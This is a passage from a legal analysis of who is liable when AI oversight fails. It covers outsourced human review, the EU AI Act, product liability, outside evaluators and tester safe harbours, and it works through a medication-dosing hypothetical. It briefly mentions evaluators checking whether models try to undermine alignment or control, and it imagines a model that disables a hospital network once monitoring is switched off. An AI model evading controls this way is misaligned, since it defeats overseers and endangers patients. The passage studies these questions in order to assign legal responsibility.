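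The category for statutory safeguards may become more important as legislators start to require human review. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a driver's brakes failed because a mechanic had repaired them badly. The driver had no reason to suspect this, but the California Supreme Court held that the duty to keep the brakes in the condition the vehicle code required was non-delegable. California's SB 1120 requires a licensed physician or another qualified professional, rather than an AI, to decide whether a health insurer may refuse care as medically unnecessary. Suppose an insurer pays a vendor for these professionals, and one of them confirms a refusal without opening the file. A patient who became sicker as a result could cite *Maloney* to argue that SB 1120 made the insurer responsible for providing a real review. The argument is untested, and federal law blocks many such claims against health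 plans that employers provide.

Routine office work such as reviewing text on a screen is unlikely to count as specially dangerous in itself. The patient would have to argue that letting software change people's medication is the dangerous activity, and that the human check is the special precaution it needs. That argument is plausible, but courts have mostly applied this category to physical work such as construction and demolition. Lord Sumption thought the corresponding English cases rested on arbitrary distinctions and might need re-examination.

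Many uses of AI probably fall outside both countries' rules. A rejected job applicant or borrower is not in the company's care and has usually lost only money. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a retailer that loses millions because an AI system underestimated demand before Christmas. Such a business can negotiate a contract and isn't vulnerable in Lord Sumption's sense. A person attacked by a stranger after a moderator misses a threatening post also has no earlier relationship of care with the platform.

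It is less clear whether chatbot companies keep a duty of oversight whatever the contract says. A lonely teenager may depend heavily on a chatbot, but the company that runs a general-purpose assistant hasn't taken that teenager into its custody or care. A company that offers an AI therapist to teenagers, with outside reviewers watching for signs of danger, would find it harder to deny that it had taken them into its care.

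By contrast, an English care home would struggle to avoid liability if it paid an outside firm to watch the alerts from an AI fall detector and nobody at the firm responded. So would an employer whose contractor failed to stop a warehouse robot before it hit one of the employer's own workers, because employers have a duty to provide a safe system of work.

### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

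The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its final Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms on 7 July 2026. The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, and a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs it, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The draft covered vicarious liability but not non-delegable duties. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) counts the new discussion of these duties among the most important additions.

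The taskforce's main example is an NHS Trust that buys an AI diagnostic tool from a developer and uses it on patients. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the Trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer. Deka Chambers explains that this is because diagnosis is an integral part of the healthcare the Trust has taken responsibility for. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* says the Trust could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that a party with a non-delegable duty is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI.

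This may go further than *Woodland*, where the council's liability depended on someone's negligence. If neither the Trust nor the developer was careless, it isn't obvious that the Trust has failed to ensure reasonable care. *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959) also creates a difficulty, because the House of Lords held that an employer was not liable to a worker for a hidden defect in a tool bought from a reputable supplier, even though the manufacturer had been negligent. Parliament later reversed that result for employees, but not for patients.

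A court could distinguish the two cases by treating an AI that reads scans, unlike a hammer or a scalpel, as performing part of the diagnosis. The claim in the running case doesn't depend on that distinction, because the reviewer is a person who can be negligent. In that respect, outsourced human review fits *Woodland* better than the taskforce's example.

After paying the patient, the Trust can try to recover money from the party at fault. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the Trust can rely on an indemnity in its contract with the developer or seek a contribution under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, which lets a court divide the cost between parties liable for the same damage. But *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) warns that a contribution may be only partial and that a contract may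 limit or exclude it.

So the vendor's $250,000 cap may well limit the chain's contribution claim too. The chain could also pursue the agent's developer or the external evaluator, whose contracts may have higher caps or none, but it would first have to show that that company was itself liable to the patient.

The statement may also help claimants when nobody kept proper records. Courts can judge a claimant's evidence generously, and the defendant's critically, if the defendant's own breach of duty made the facts hard to prove. The taskforce suggests this could apply if a professional should have recorded a decision about whether an AI's output was reliable but did not. In the running case, the useful evidence is what the reviewer saw on the screen and for how long. If those in the chain failed to keep that information when they should have, a court may be more willing to accept that a proper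 check would have caught the tenfold dose.

The statement is non-binding, and Mills & Reeve quote its warning that nobody should rely on it "as being relevant to any particular circumstances". It also excludes issues that arise from public authorities' use of AI, according to Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group that supported its authors. That exclusion is slightly at odds with an example about an NHS Trust, although the Trust's duty to its patients is an ordinary matter of negligence law. English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* points out, so they will probably take this one seriously. Its account of non-delegable duties should carry most weight where it follows *Woodland* closely.

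### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for overseeing a high-risk system between its provider, roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the market, and its deployer, the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, as adopted in 2024, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build safeguards into the product, specify safeguards for the deployer to set up, or do both. The overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

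In the running case, the agent's provider would be responsible for a screen that shows the new dose without the old one, and the chain, as deployer, would be responsible for a quota that leaves nine seconds for each decision. Article 26 requires the chain to give the overseers "necessary support" as well as competence, training and authority. The chain must also use the system according to the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and suspend its use if it has reason to think that following those instructions could create a serious risk.

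Article 26 refers to overseers as "natural persons", meaning human beings, and does not require them to be the deployer's employees. Article 26(3) also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so an outside firm's staff can probably do the job. Article 4 also suggests this. As amended in 2026, it requires deployers to support the AI literacy of their staff and of other people who operate AI systems on their behalf, although deployers need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

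A hirer that outsources oversight to a vendor is still the deployer. If the vendor supplies untrained reviewers, or punishes them for rejecting too many outputs, the hirer has failed to assign the task to people with the necessary training and authority. The maximum fine for breaching Article 26 of the AI Act is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). The hirer may recover some of its losses from the vendor under their contract, but it cannot transfer the duty. The fine does not compensate the patient, and the Act gives injured people no general right to damages, so they have to use the breach as evidence in a claim under national law.

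Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety approval. An agent that changes patients' doses would probably count as a medical device that needs such approval, so those in the chain would have until August 2028 to comply.

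A chain might have longer to comply, because the duties apply to a system already on the market by the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The same exemption covers further copies of the same model, so a chain could apparently start using an unchanged agent in 2029 without having to comply with Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities, probably including the equivalent agent in a public hospital, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

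The new regulation also lets the European Commission limit some requirements for AI in regulated products if existing safety law gives at least equal protection. For some medical devices, the Commission could therefore reduce the provider's design duties under Article 14, but not the deployer's duty under Article 26 to assign suitable people.

Technical standards are late too. A provider that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which its author updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still working on the others. Hirers therefore have no official standard yet for how much time a reviewer needs.

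### Can outsourced review be part of a defective product?

In England, the patient probably couldn't bring a strict product liability claim against the developer of an agent that is only software. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 mainly covers physical goods, and the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing whether to extend it to software. Clyde & Co suggest that radiology equipment with built-in AI might be covered but a clinician's chatbot might not.

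The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to apply to earlier ones. An injured person must prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but not negligence. The damage can include death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some losses of property or data, but not a purely financial loss such as missing out on a job.

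The main defendant is the manufacturer, which is normally the agent's developer but would be the chain if it had developed the agent for its own use. A chain that only bought the agent would usually fall outside the directive, unless it put its own name on the product or substantially modified it.

The manufacturer is also responsible for some services. The directive defines a "related service" as a digital service that is integrated into a product or connected to it, and without which the product could not perform one of its functions. One of the directive's examples is the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. The review in the running case meets part of this definition, because the reviewers work through software connected to the agent, and the agent cannot change a prescription without them.

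Human review may not count as a related service because the service must be "digital". The directive does not cover services as such, and a person exercising judgement is not much like a stream of traffic data. A claimant could argue that the agent receives only a digital signal, approve or reject, and that its safety depends on that signal whether a person or another program sends it. A court could go either way. The case for a related service is much weaker for review after the event, because the product works without it, and for external evaluation, which audit laws may regulate separately.

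Even if the review is a related service, the manufacturer is responsible for it only if it is within the "manufacturer's control". This means that the manufacturer supplies the review, or authorises or consents to another company supplying it. A developer that sells a "human-reviewed" agent and hires the reviewers clearly has control. If the chain later found its own vendor, the developer could argue that it had only made the connection possible, which doesn't count as consent.

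Where both conditions are met, the developer cannot defend itself by saying that the product was sound when released and became defective only because of the review. The vendor might also be strictly liable as the manufacturer of a defective component, even if it thought it was selling people's time.

The patient may not need to win this argument, because they could make the simpler claim that the agent was defective for proposing ten times the correct dose. Under Article 13 of the directive, a third party's careless act or omission that contributed to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person, so the developer could not deduct a share for the reviewer's mistake. Article 15 also prevents the developer from using a contract to limit what it owes the patient. The developer could still argue that the agent was not defective, since it was designed to make suggestions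 for a careful professional to check. But courts must consider how people will foreseeably use a product, and a developer can easily foresee that some reviewers will be hurried.

Once it applies, Article 14 of the AI Act may help with that dispute. The directive rebuttably presumes that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. A screen that hid the previous dose might be such a breach. The chain's breach of Article 26 would help less, because it concerns how the chain organised its staff rather than whether the product was safe.

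A patient of a chain that bought its agent therefore has to sue the chain under national negligence or contract law. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made such claims somewhat easier. Under the European Commission's 2022 draft, if a claimant proved that the user of a high-risk system had failed to monitor it according to its instructions, a court could presume that this failure had caused the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Without it, recent changes in European law do little to help claimants sue companies that fail to oversee AI systems, though they do help with claims against the companies that make them.

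### How the EU regulates outsourcing by investment firms

Financial regulators have dealt with a similar problem for longer, and their rules are more detailed about what a company must do after it outsources. Under Article 31 of Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565, an investment firm that outsources a critical or important function remains "fully responsible" for its legal obligations, and the outsourcing must not alter its obligations to clients. Suppose a firm used an AI to recommend investments and paid a vendor to check whether each recommendation suited the client. If that check was a critical or important function, the firm could not avoid responsibility for unsuitable advice by blaming the vendor.

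The firm must also establish that the vendor has the ability and resources for the work, measure its performance, and act when the work seems inadequate. It must keep enough expertise of its own to supervise the vendor and be able to end the contract. The regulator must have access to relevant data and to the vendor's premises. Article 26 of the AI Act has no comparable list for those who hire outside overseers. However, a bank that uses AI for credit scoring can satisfy the Act's monitoring duty by following the financial rules on internal governance.

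The investment rule is weaker than *Woodland* in that it establishes whom the regulator should hold responsible, but whether a client can recover damages for a breach depends largely on national law. Its advantage is that a firm can breach it before anyone has lost money. If a similar rule applied to the clinic chain, a regulator could ask how the chain measured the reviewers' work, and the chain would find an average approval time of eight seconds difficult to explain even if every prescription so far had been correct.

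## Is an outside evaluator or auditor liable for what it misses?

The external evaluator in the running case passed the agent that later proposed the tenfold dose. If the clinic chain hired the evaluator, the chain can sue under their contract, which probably caps the damages. The patient has no contract with the evaluator and has to show that it owed a duty of care to people it had no dealings with.

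### Negligent undertaking

In American law, a person who takes on a protective job can acquire a duty to strangers to do it carefully. Lawyers call this negligent undertaking. Section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* covers anyone who provides a service to another, for payment or for nothing, and who should recognise that third parties need the service for their protection. If the provider is careless and a third party suffers physical harm as a result, the provider is liable if at least one of three conditions holds:

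- The carelessness increased the risk of the harm.
- The provider had undertaken to perform a duty that its client owed to the third party.
- The harm happened because the client or the third party relied on the service.

An increase in risk is hard to prove because a test that misses a fault usually leaves the agent as dangerous as it was before, and many courts hold that failing to reduce a danger does not count as increasing it. The patient would need further evidence, such as proof that the evaluator recommended a change that introduced the error.

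The patient could argue instead that the evaluator took over the chain's duty to check the agent before using it on patients. This argument is strongest if the chain left all the testing to the evaluator. Some courts reject it if the provider only added to checks the client was still doing.

Reliance is probably the patient's best argument. Suppose the chain had planned for a pharmacist to confirm every dose change, but dropped the plan when the agent passed its test. An internal email giving the test result as the reason would be strong evidence of reliance. The patient needn't have known about the test, because the client's reliance is enough.

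An evaluator that works for free has no special protection from liability. In *Nelson v. Union Wire Rope* (1964), the Illinois Supreme Court, applying Florida law, upheld a verdict against an insurer that had inspected a building site free of charge before a hoist fell and killed several workers. But the evaluator's duty covers only the work it took on. If the evaluator in the running case had agreed only to test whether the agent leaked medical records, it would not be liable for missing a dosing error.

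### Strangers who lose money

Section 324A doesn't cover purely financial loss, and courts have been much less willing to let strangers recover money they lost because of a careless check. The leading cases concern accountants.

In 1924, the accountants Touche, Niven & Co. certified a balance sheet showing that Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, was worth more than $1 million. Stern was in fact insolvent, and its managers had falsified the books. The accountants supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders, but without knowing which ones. One of those lenders, Ultramares, lost its money when Stern collapsed.

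In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court rejected a lender's negligence claim against accountants. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared exposing accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But he allowed a new trial for fraud, because a jury might infer from extremely careless work that the accountants did not really believe what they certified. Many states have since adopted a somewhat wider rule from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. Under that rule, someone can sue for negligence if they belong to a limited group that the accountant knew the client intended to influence, and if the transaction was roughly the kind the accountant had in mind.

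English law reached a similar position in *Caparo Industries plc v Dickman* (1990). Caparo, which already owned shares in the electronics company Fidelity, bought the rest after reading Fidelity's audited accounts. It alleged that the accounts reported a profit of £1.3 million when Fidelity had actually lost more than £400,000. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed no duty to Caparo as an investor. The law requires audits so that shareholders as a body can supervise the managers, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares.

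Applied to AI, these cases make it hard for an investor, or a business that bought a model after reading a favourable report online, to recover its losses from the evaluator. An insurer would have a better claim if the evaluator wrote the report for it, or knew the developer would use the report to obtain a particular policy.

### Strangers who are physically hurt

Courts treat physical injuries differently from financial losses for several reasons. They value people's bodies above their money. A lender can make its own enquiries or charge more interest to cover the risk, whereas a patient or passenger can do very little. An accident also tends to injure a limited number of people, while any number of investors can read the same accounts.

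That last reason is weaker for AI, because millions of people may use the same model. An evaluator that misses a dangerous fault could also face claims from an "indeterminate class" of injured people. Courts haven't had to decide whether this should change the rule.

In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), an inspector certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly, and it crashed on a test flight with a passenger on board. The passenger alleged that the propeller did not match the gearbox. The English Court of Appeal held that the inspector and the flying association that had approved him owed the passenger a duty of care. The aircraft could not lawfully fly without the certificate, so the inspector had real power over whether the passenger was exposed to the danger. An AI evaluator would be in a similar position if a hirer had promised its regulator not to use an agent unless the evaluator passed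 it. The evaluator could distinguish *Perrett* more easily if its report was one of several things the hirer considered when deciding whether to use the agent.

In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a California appeal court allowed a shopper to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* over shoes that carried the magazine's seal of approval. Zayda Hanberry had bought the shoes, slipped on a vinyl floor and been injured. She alleged that the soles were dangerously slippery and that Hearst, the publisher, had endorsed the shoes without properly examining them. The court let her claim negligent misrepresentation because Hearst had lent its reputation to the product for its own profit and encouraged shoppers to trust it. It refused to hold Hearst strictly liable in the way a manufacturer would be. If a clinic chain put an evaluator's badge on its website, its patients would have a similar argument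 against the evaluator, provided that the evaluator had agreed to the badge's use and the patients had relied on it.

### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

The largest body of litigation against a safety certifier concerns the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which sold breast implants to several hundred thousand women worldwide. PIP had told its certifier, the German company TÜV Rheinland, that it used an approved medical silicone, but it filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone. The French authorities discovered this in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. PIP was soon insolvent, so many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland.

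Under EU law at the time, a manufacturer of such implants could not sell them until an independent "notified body" had approved its quality system and design file. The manufacturer chose and paid the notified body. TÜV Rheinland had to assess whether PIP's procedures for designing, making and inspecting implants would produce what the file described, and then check periodically that PIP was following them. It could visit unannounced, but the rules did not expressly require it to do so or to test finished implants. Between 1998 and 2008, it visited PIP eight times, always with notice. It never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested.

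Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, claimed €40,000 from the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice what the certifier's duties were and whether they existed for her benefit.

In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* in February 2017, the EU court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply with the rules, it had to take all the steps needed to find out. The court accepted that the rules aimed to protect patients and that the notified body's role included protecting them. This did not automatically entitle patients to damages, which depended on national law.

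Schmitt lost in June 2017 because the German court saw nothing in the established facts that should have made TÜV Rheinland suspicious. But in 2020, in a public health insurer's claim for the cost of removing implants, the same court held that a notified body could be liable in tort to patients if it culpably broke the certification rules. It sent the case back to the appeal court in Nuremberg, which had dismissed the claim too readily.

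French courts disagreed for years. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the judgment in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned that reversal in 2018 and sent the case to Paris. Meanwhile, the Toulon court had ordered TÜV Rheinland to make provisional payments of €3,000 each to about 20,000 other women. In 2021, the appeal courts in Aix-en-Provence and Paris each held TÜV Rheinland liable, though the Paris court found fault only from September 2006. Much of the argument in France was about PIP's purchasing records, because PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the implants it was selling. Disputes over individual women's damages continued after the 2021 rulings.

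TÜV Rheinland has always said that PIP deceived it too, and a criminal court in Marseille agreed when it convicted PIP's managers. The French judgments show that being deceived doesn't necessarily excuse a certifier, since part of its job is to notice when a manufacturer isn't telling the truth. The EU also changed the certification rules through its 2017 Medical Device Regulation, which requires notified bodies to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years.

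The EU court's approach would suit AI evaluation fairly well. An evaluator would not have to find every fault, but it would have to investigate warning signs, such as a developer's logs that contradict what its staff have said. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out four levels of assurance for audits of advanced AI companies, the highest of which would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the two highest levels infeasible for now, so a court could hardly expect an evaluator to have reached them. Comparing a company's statements with its own records, as the French courts expected of TÜV Rheinland, is much easier.

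### What AI evaluators have agreed to

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested models without seeing much of what happened inside the companies. Two developers have now let evaluators work on their premises.

Anthropic has given six METR employees equipment, workspace and access similar to those of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants evaluators to examine the material and publish reasoned conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

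The first results show how much this power can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose these redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Redactions had mattered less in an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR could state that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it identified.

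OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication, though the detailed terms vary.

Apollo Research tests AI models for deception and has six people working at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them, or have done so during internal use (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose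 the refusal. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms.

The nonprofit research lab Transluce has published the fullest list of conditions, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce controls the text of its report and can reveal whether restrictions affected its conclusions. It will also give the complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

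METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, thinks this looks more like contract work for the company than independent assessment.

Some researchers think OpenAI gives its outside assessors too little access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them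 over time.

None of these organisations appears to have published terms on liability or indemnity. The conditions Transluce lists cover access, payment, staff, disputes and publication, but not who would pay if an injured person sued. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) announced that it had helped METR negotiate the agreements for its earlier pilot, but did not disclose their terms. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees.

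The missing terms could matter a lot to a small evaluator. If the developer has promised to cover claims by outsiders, the evaluator is fairly safe as long as the developer can pay, but a single serious claim could bankrupt an evaluator that has promised to cover the developer's losses. Neither promise would bind an injured person.

### Could an injured person sue one of these evaluators?

Suppose an assessor carelessly misreads OpenAI's records and reports that no model has tried to evade its controls during internal use. OpenAI then switches off an expensive monitoring system. A few weeks later, a model disables a hospital's network, and a patient dies. The monitoring system would have caught the model. The patient's family would have a plausible claim against the assessor under section 324A, because OpenAI relied on the assessor's work.

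An assessor that writes mainly for the developer might be more exposed to this argument than one that writes for the public. The developer is more likely to change its safeguards in response to private technical advice than to a public report that covers things it already knows. An evaluator that tests a model without the developer's involvement, as METR has done with some Chinese models, may fall outside section 324A because it isn't clearly providing a service to anyone in particular.

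The family would also have to prove what a careful assessor would have done. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. A court can't simply compare the assessor's work with professional standards, as it could with an accountant's. It might instead use the assessor's own published methods, or AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that covers topics including access, resources and freedom of analysis. Transluce plans to use that standard to document its working conditions. Some mistakes would be easy to judge without any standard, such as testing the wrong version of a model or never opening half of the records.

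Restrictions on access help the assessor's defence. If it asked for certain logs and OpenAI refused, the assessor can argue that it could not have found the problem, especially if it reported the refusal. If Transluce instead found a danger and OpenAI redacted it from the public report, OpenAI and the board committee that received the complete findings would still know about it. The injured person's claim would then mostly be against OpenAI for failing to act, much like the claims over Tumbler Ridge.

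In the running case, the patient should find out what the evaluator reported privately to the chain as well as what it published. If a private report recommended tests at unusual doses and the chain never ran them, the evaluator has a good defence and the chain has a serious problem. If the evaluator wrote "safe for unsupervised changes of medication" after testing only routine renewals, the patient has a much better claim against the evaluator.

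### Compulsory audits and licences

These arrangements are voluntary, but Illinois will require similar ones starting in 2028. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Injured outsiders may find it easier to link a compulsory audit to their own protection than a voluntary one, because they can argue that the legislature required it for that purpose and that the auditor must have known this. The auditor could reply that the audit has a narrower purpose, such as informing the state. The auditors in *Caparo* succeeded with a similar argument about purpose. The injured person would still need a claim under ordinary tort law unless the Illinois courts interpret SB 315 as creating its own right to damages.

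The law on financial loss might also change slightly. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, someone with a public duty to provide information can be liable to anyone the duty is meant to protect, for losses in the transactions it is meant to cover. A business that lost money might try to use this rule against an AI auditor, but the auditor could argue that the duty is the developer's. An Illinois statute protects accountants from most negligence claims by people who aren't their clients, but a specialist AI evaluator could not count on it because it applies to accountants.

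People in Congress disagree about whether evaluators should need a licence. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that a leaked draft bill, which Anthropic had circulated privately, would not require one. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress.

Licensing evaluators could help an injured person by giving the court a standard to apply. The licensing body could require evaluators to carry insurance, as the EU's AI Act does for the notified bodies that certify some high-risk systems, and could remove careless evaluators before they hurt anyone. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar scheme, with an accreditation programme for AI auditors and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke their accreditation.

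The objection to licensing evaluators is that there may be too few qualified ones. After the PIP scandal, the EU made it harder to become a notified body. The number of notified bodies fell, and manufacturers complained of long waits for certification. If only a few large firms could afford an AI evaluator's licence, the nonprofits that developed many of the methods might have to stop. A licensing body would also have to define competent evaluation before evaluators agree on what it is.

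### Would more liability make evaluators more careful?

An evaluator that depends on a developer has reasons to please it. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, though it admits that pooled or government funding would be better. Experiments on auditors suggest that being paid by the party they evaluate can affect what they report. The threat of a lawsuit creates an opposing incentive, because an evaluator that might have to compensate victims has a reason to insist on seeing the logs and to refuse to pass a system if the developer won't show them.

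Even a nonprofit can be liable in this way. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld a verdict against an association that set standards for blood banks and accredited them. William Snyder had contracted HIV from a transfusion in 1984, when the association was still resisting additional screening of donated blood. The jury assigned the association 30% of the fault. It survived and continued to accredit blood banks. But the case concerned standards the association chose during several months of public debate, and an evaluator that misses one flaw among thousands of records may be much less blameworthy.

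Cost is the main argument against liability. Suppose an evaluator charges $100,000 to test the agent in the running case. If there is a one in thirty chance that it will carelessly miss a flaw that costs a patient $3 million, and it must pay the whole loss, its expected liability equals its fee. An ordinary business would raise its price or buy insurance. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although developers supply access and computing credits. Transluce is also unpaid for its pilot, so neither can pass the cost of insurance on to a client. Both could ask donors to pay for it, if an insurer would cover such an unfamiliar risk.

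The House of Lords took this kind of argument seriously in *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), usually known as *The Nicholas H*. A surveyor from a classification society, a nonprofit body that inspects ships, let a cracked ship continue its voyage after temporary repairs. The ship sank, and the cargo owners sued the society. The judges rejected the claim by four to one, even though the loss was physical. One reason was that liability might make such societies reluctant to inspect the ships that most needed it. Liability could similarly lead AI evaluators to avoid the most dangerous models. But the cargo owners had insurance and a claim against the shipowner. Three years later, the Court of Appeal still found a duty to the injured passenger in *Perrett*.

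Liability might also make evaluators' reports less useful. A lawyer might advise an evaluator to replace "this safeguard fails against a determined attacker" with "results varied across conditions". The evaluator might also prefer not to give an overall opinion. This would hurt regulators and customers, who need a clear conclusion, because redactions have already removed much of the evidence they would need to reach their own.

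Some caution from evaluators is desirable, however. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings and withdraw a finding automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. A sentence such as "we tested version 3 for two weeks and could not examine its training data" protects the evaluator and helps the reader. Courts can encourage such precision by holding evaluators to what they claimed to have checked, rather than treating every missed flaw as negligence.

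Courts have hardly begun to consider whether AI evaluators are liable, so there is little direct evidence about how evaluators respond to liability. The case for holding them liable seems strongest when someone has been physically injured and the evaluator ignored an obvious warning or claimed to have done work it had not done. The case is weaker when an evaluator honestly failed to discover a new kind of misbehaviour, because it would probably lose a great deal of money in a lawsuit and learn little about how to do better.

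### Protecting good-faith testers

Evaluators can also face legal action from the companies whose systems they test. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe AI models risk losing access or receiving legal threats. Many companies' terms of use prohibit the techniques red-teamers need, such as trying to bypass a safeguard. A company that objects to the result could close the tester's account, sue for breach of contract or claim that the tester broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law.

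In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies adopt a "safe harbor", a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing flaws. Security researchers already have some similar protection, because the US Department of Justice has had a policy since 2022 of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the anti-hacking law. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it is less clear how it applies to a researcher who finds that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice than to one who finds a conventional security hole.

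The case for protecting testers against developers is strong, because this protection takes nothing away from people the AI injures. Suppose an unpaid researcher had found the dosing fault in the running case a month earlier, but kept quiet because the developer's terms banned such tests. Protection might have prevented the patient's injury. A dishonest tester could abuse the protection to steal data or publish instructions for an attack, so most proposals require testers to respect privacy and give the company time to fix a problem.

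Protecting evaluators from injured people's claims is harder to justify. If the evaluator in the running case had complete immunity and the chain was insolvent, the patient might collect only the vendor's $500,000, however careless the evaluator had been. Brundage and colleagues therefore want safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing that avoid a "liability gap" and apply only to auditors who follow established best practices. That condition is sensible, although several of them have an interest in the outcome because they work for organisations that perform such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

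Lawmakers could go further by protecting evaluators only against claims of ordinary negligence and leaving them liable for gross negligence or for concealing what they found. This would resemble Cardozo's ruling in *Ultramares* that a lender could not sue accountants for a mere mistake but could still try to show that they had certified accounts they did not really believe. Lawmakers could also require insurance or create a compensation fund for patients with serious injuries. Legally protecting a developer because its model has passed an outside check is a separate and more controversial idea, since it would also limit claims against the company that built the model.

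## Who answers for a remote helper's mistake with a self-driving car?

Remote helpers assist self-driving cars while the cars are on the road, whereas evaluators usually finish their work long before anyone gets hurt. Companies log what the helpers do, so investigators can sometimes match one helper's answer to one dangerous manoeuvre, as they did after a Waymo robotaxi passed a school bus in Austin, Texas, in January 2026.

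### Advice and remote driving

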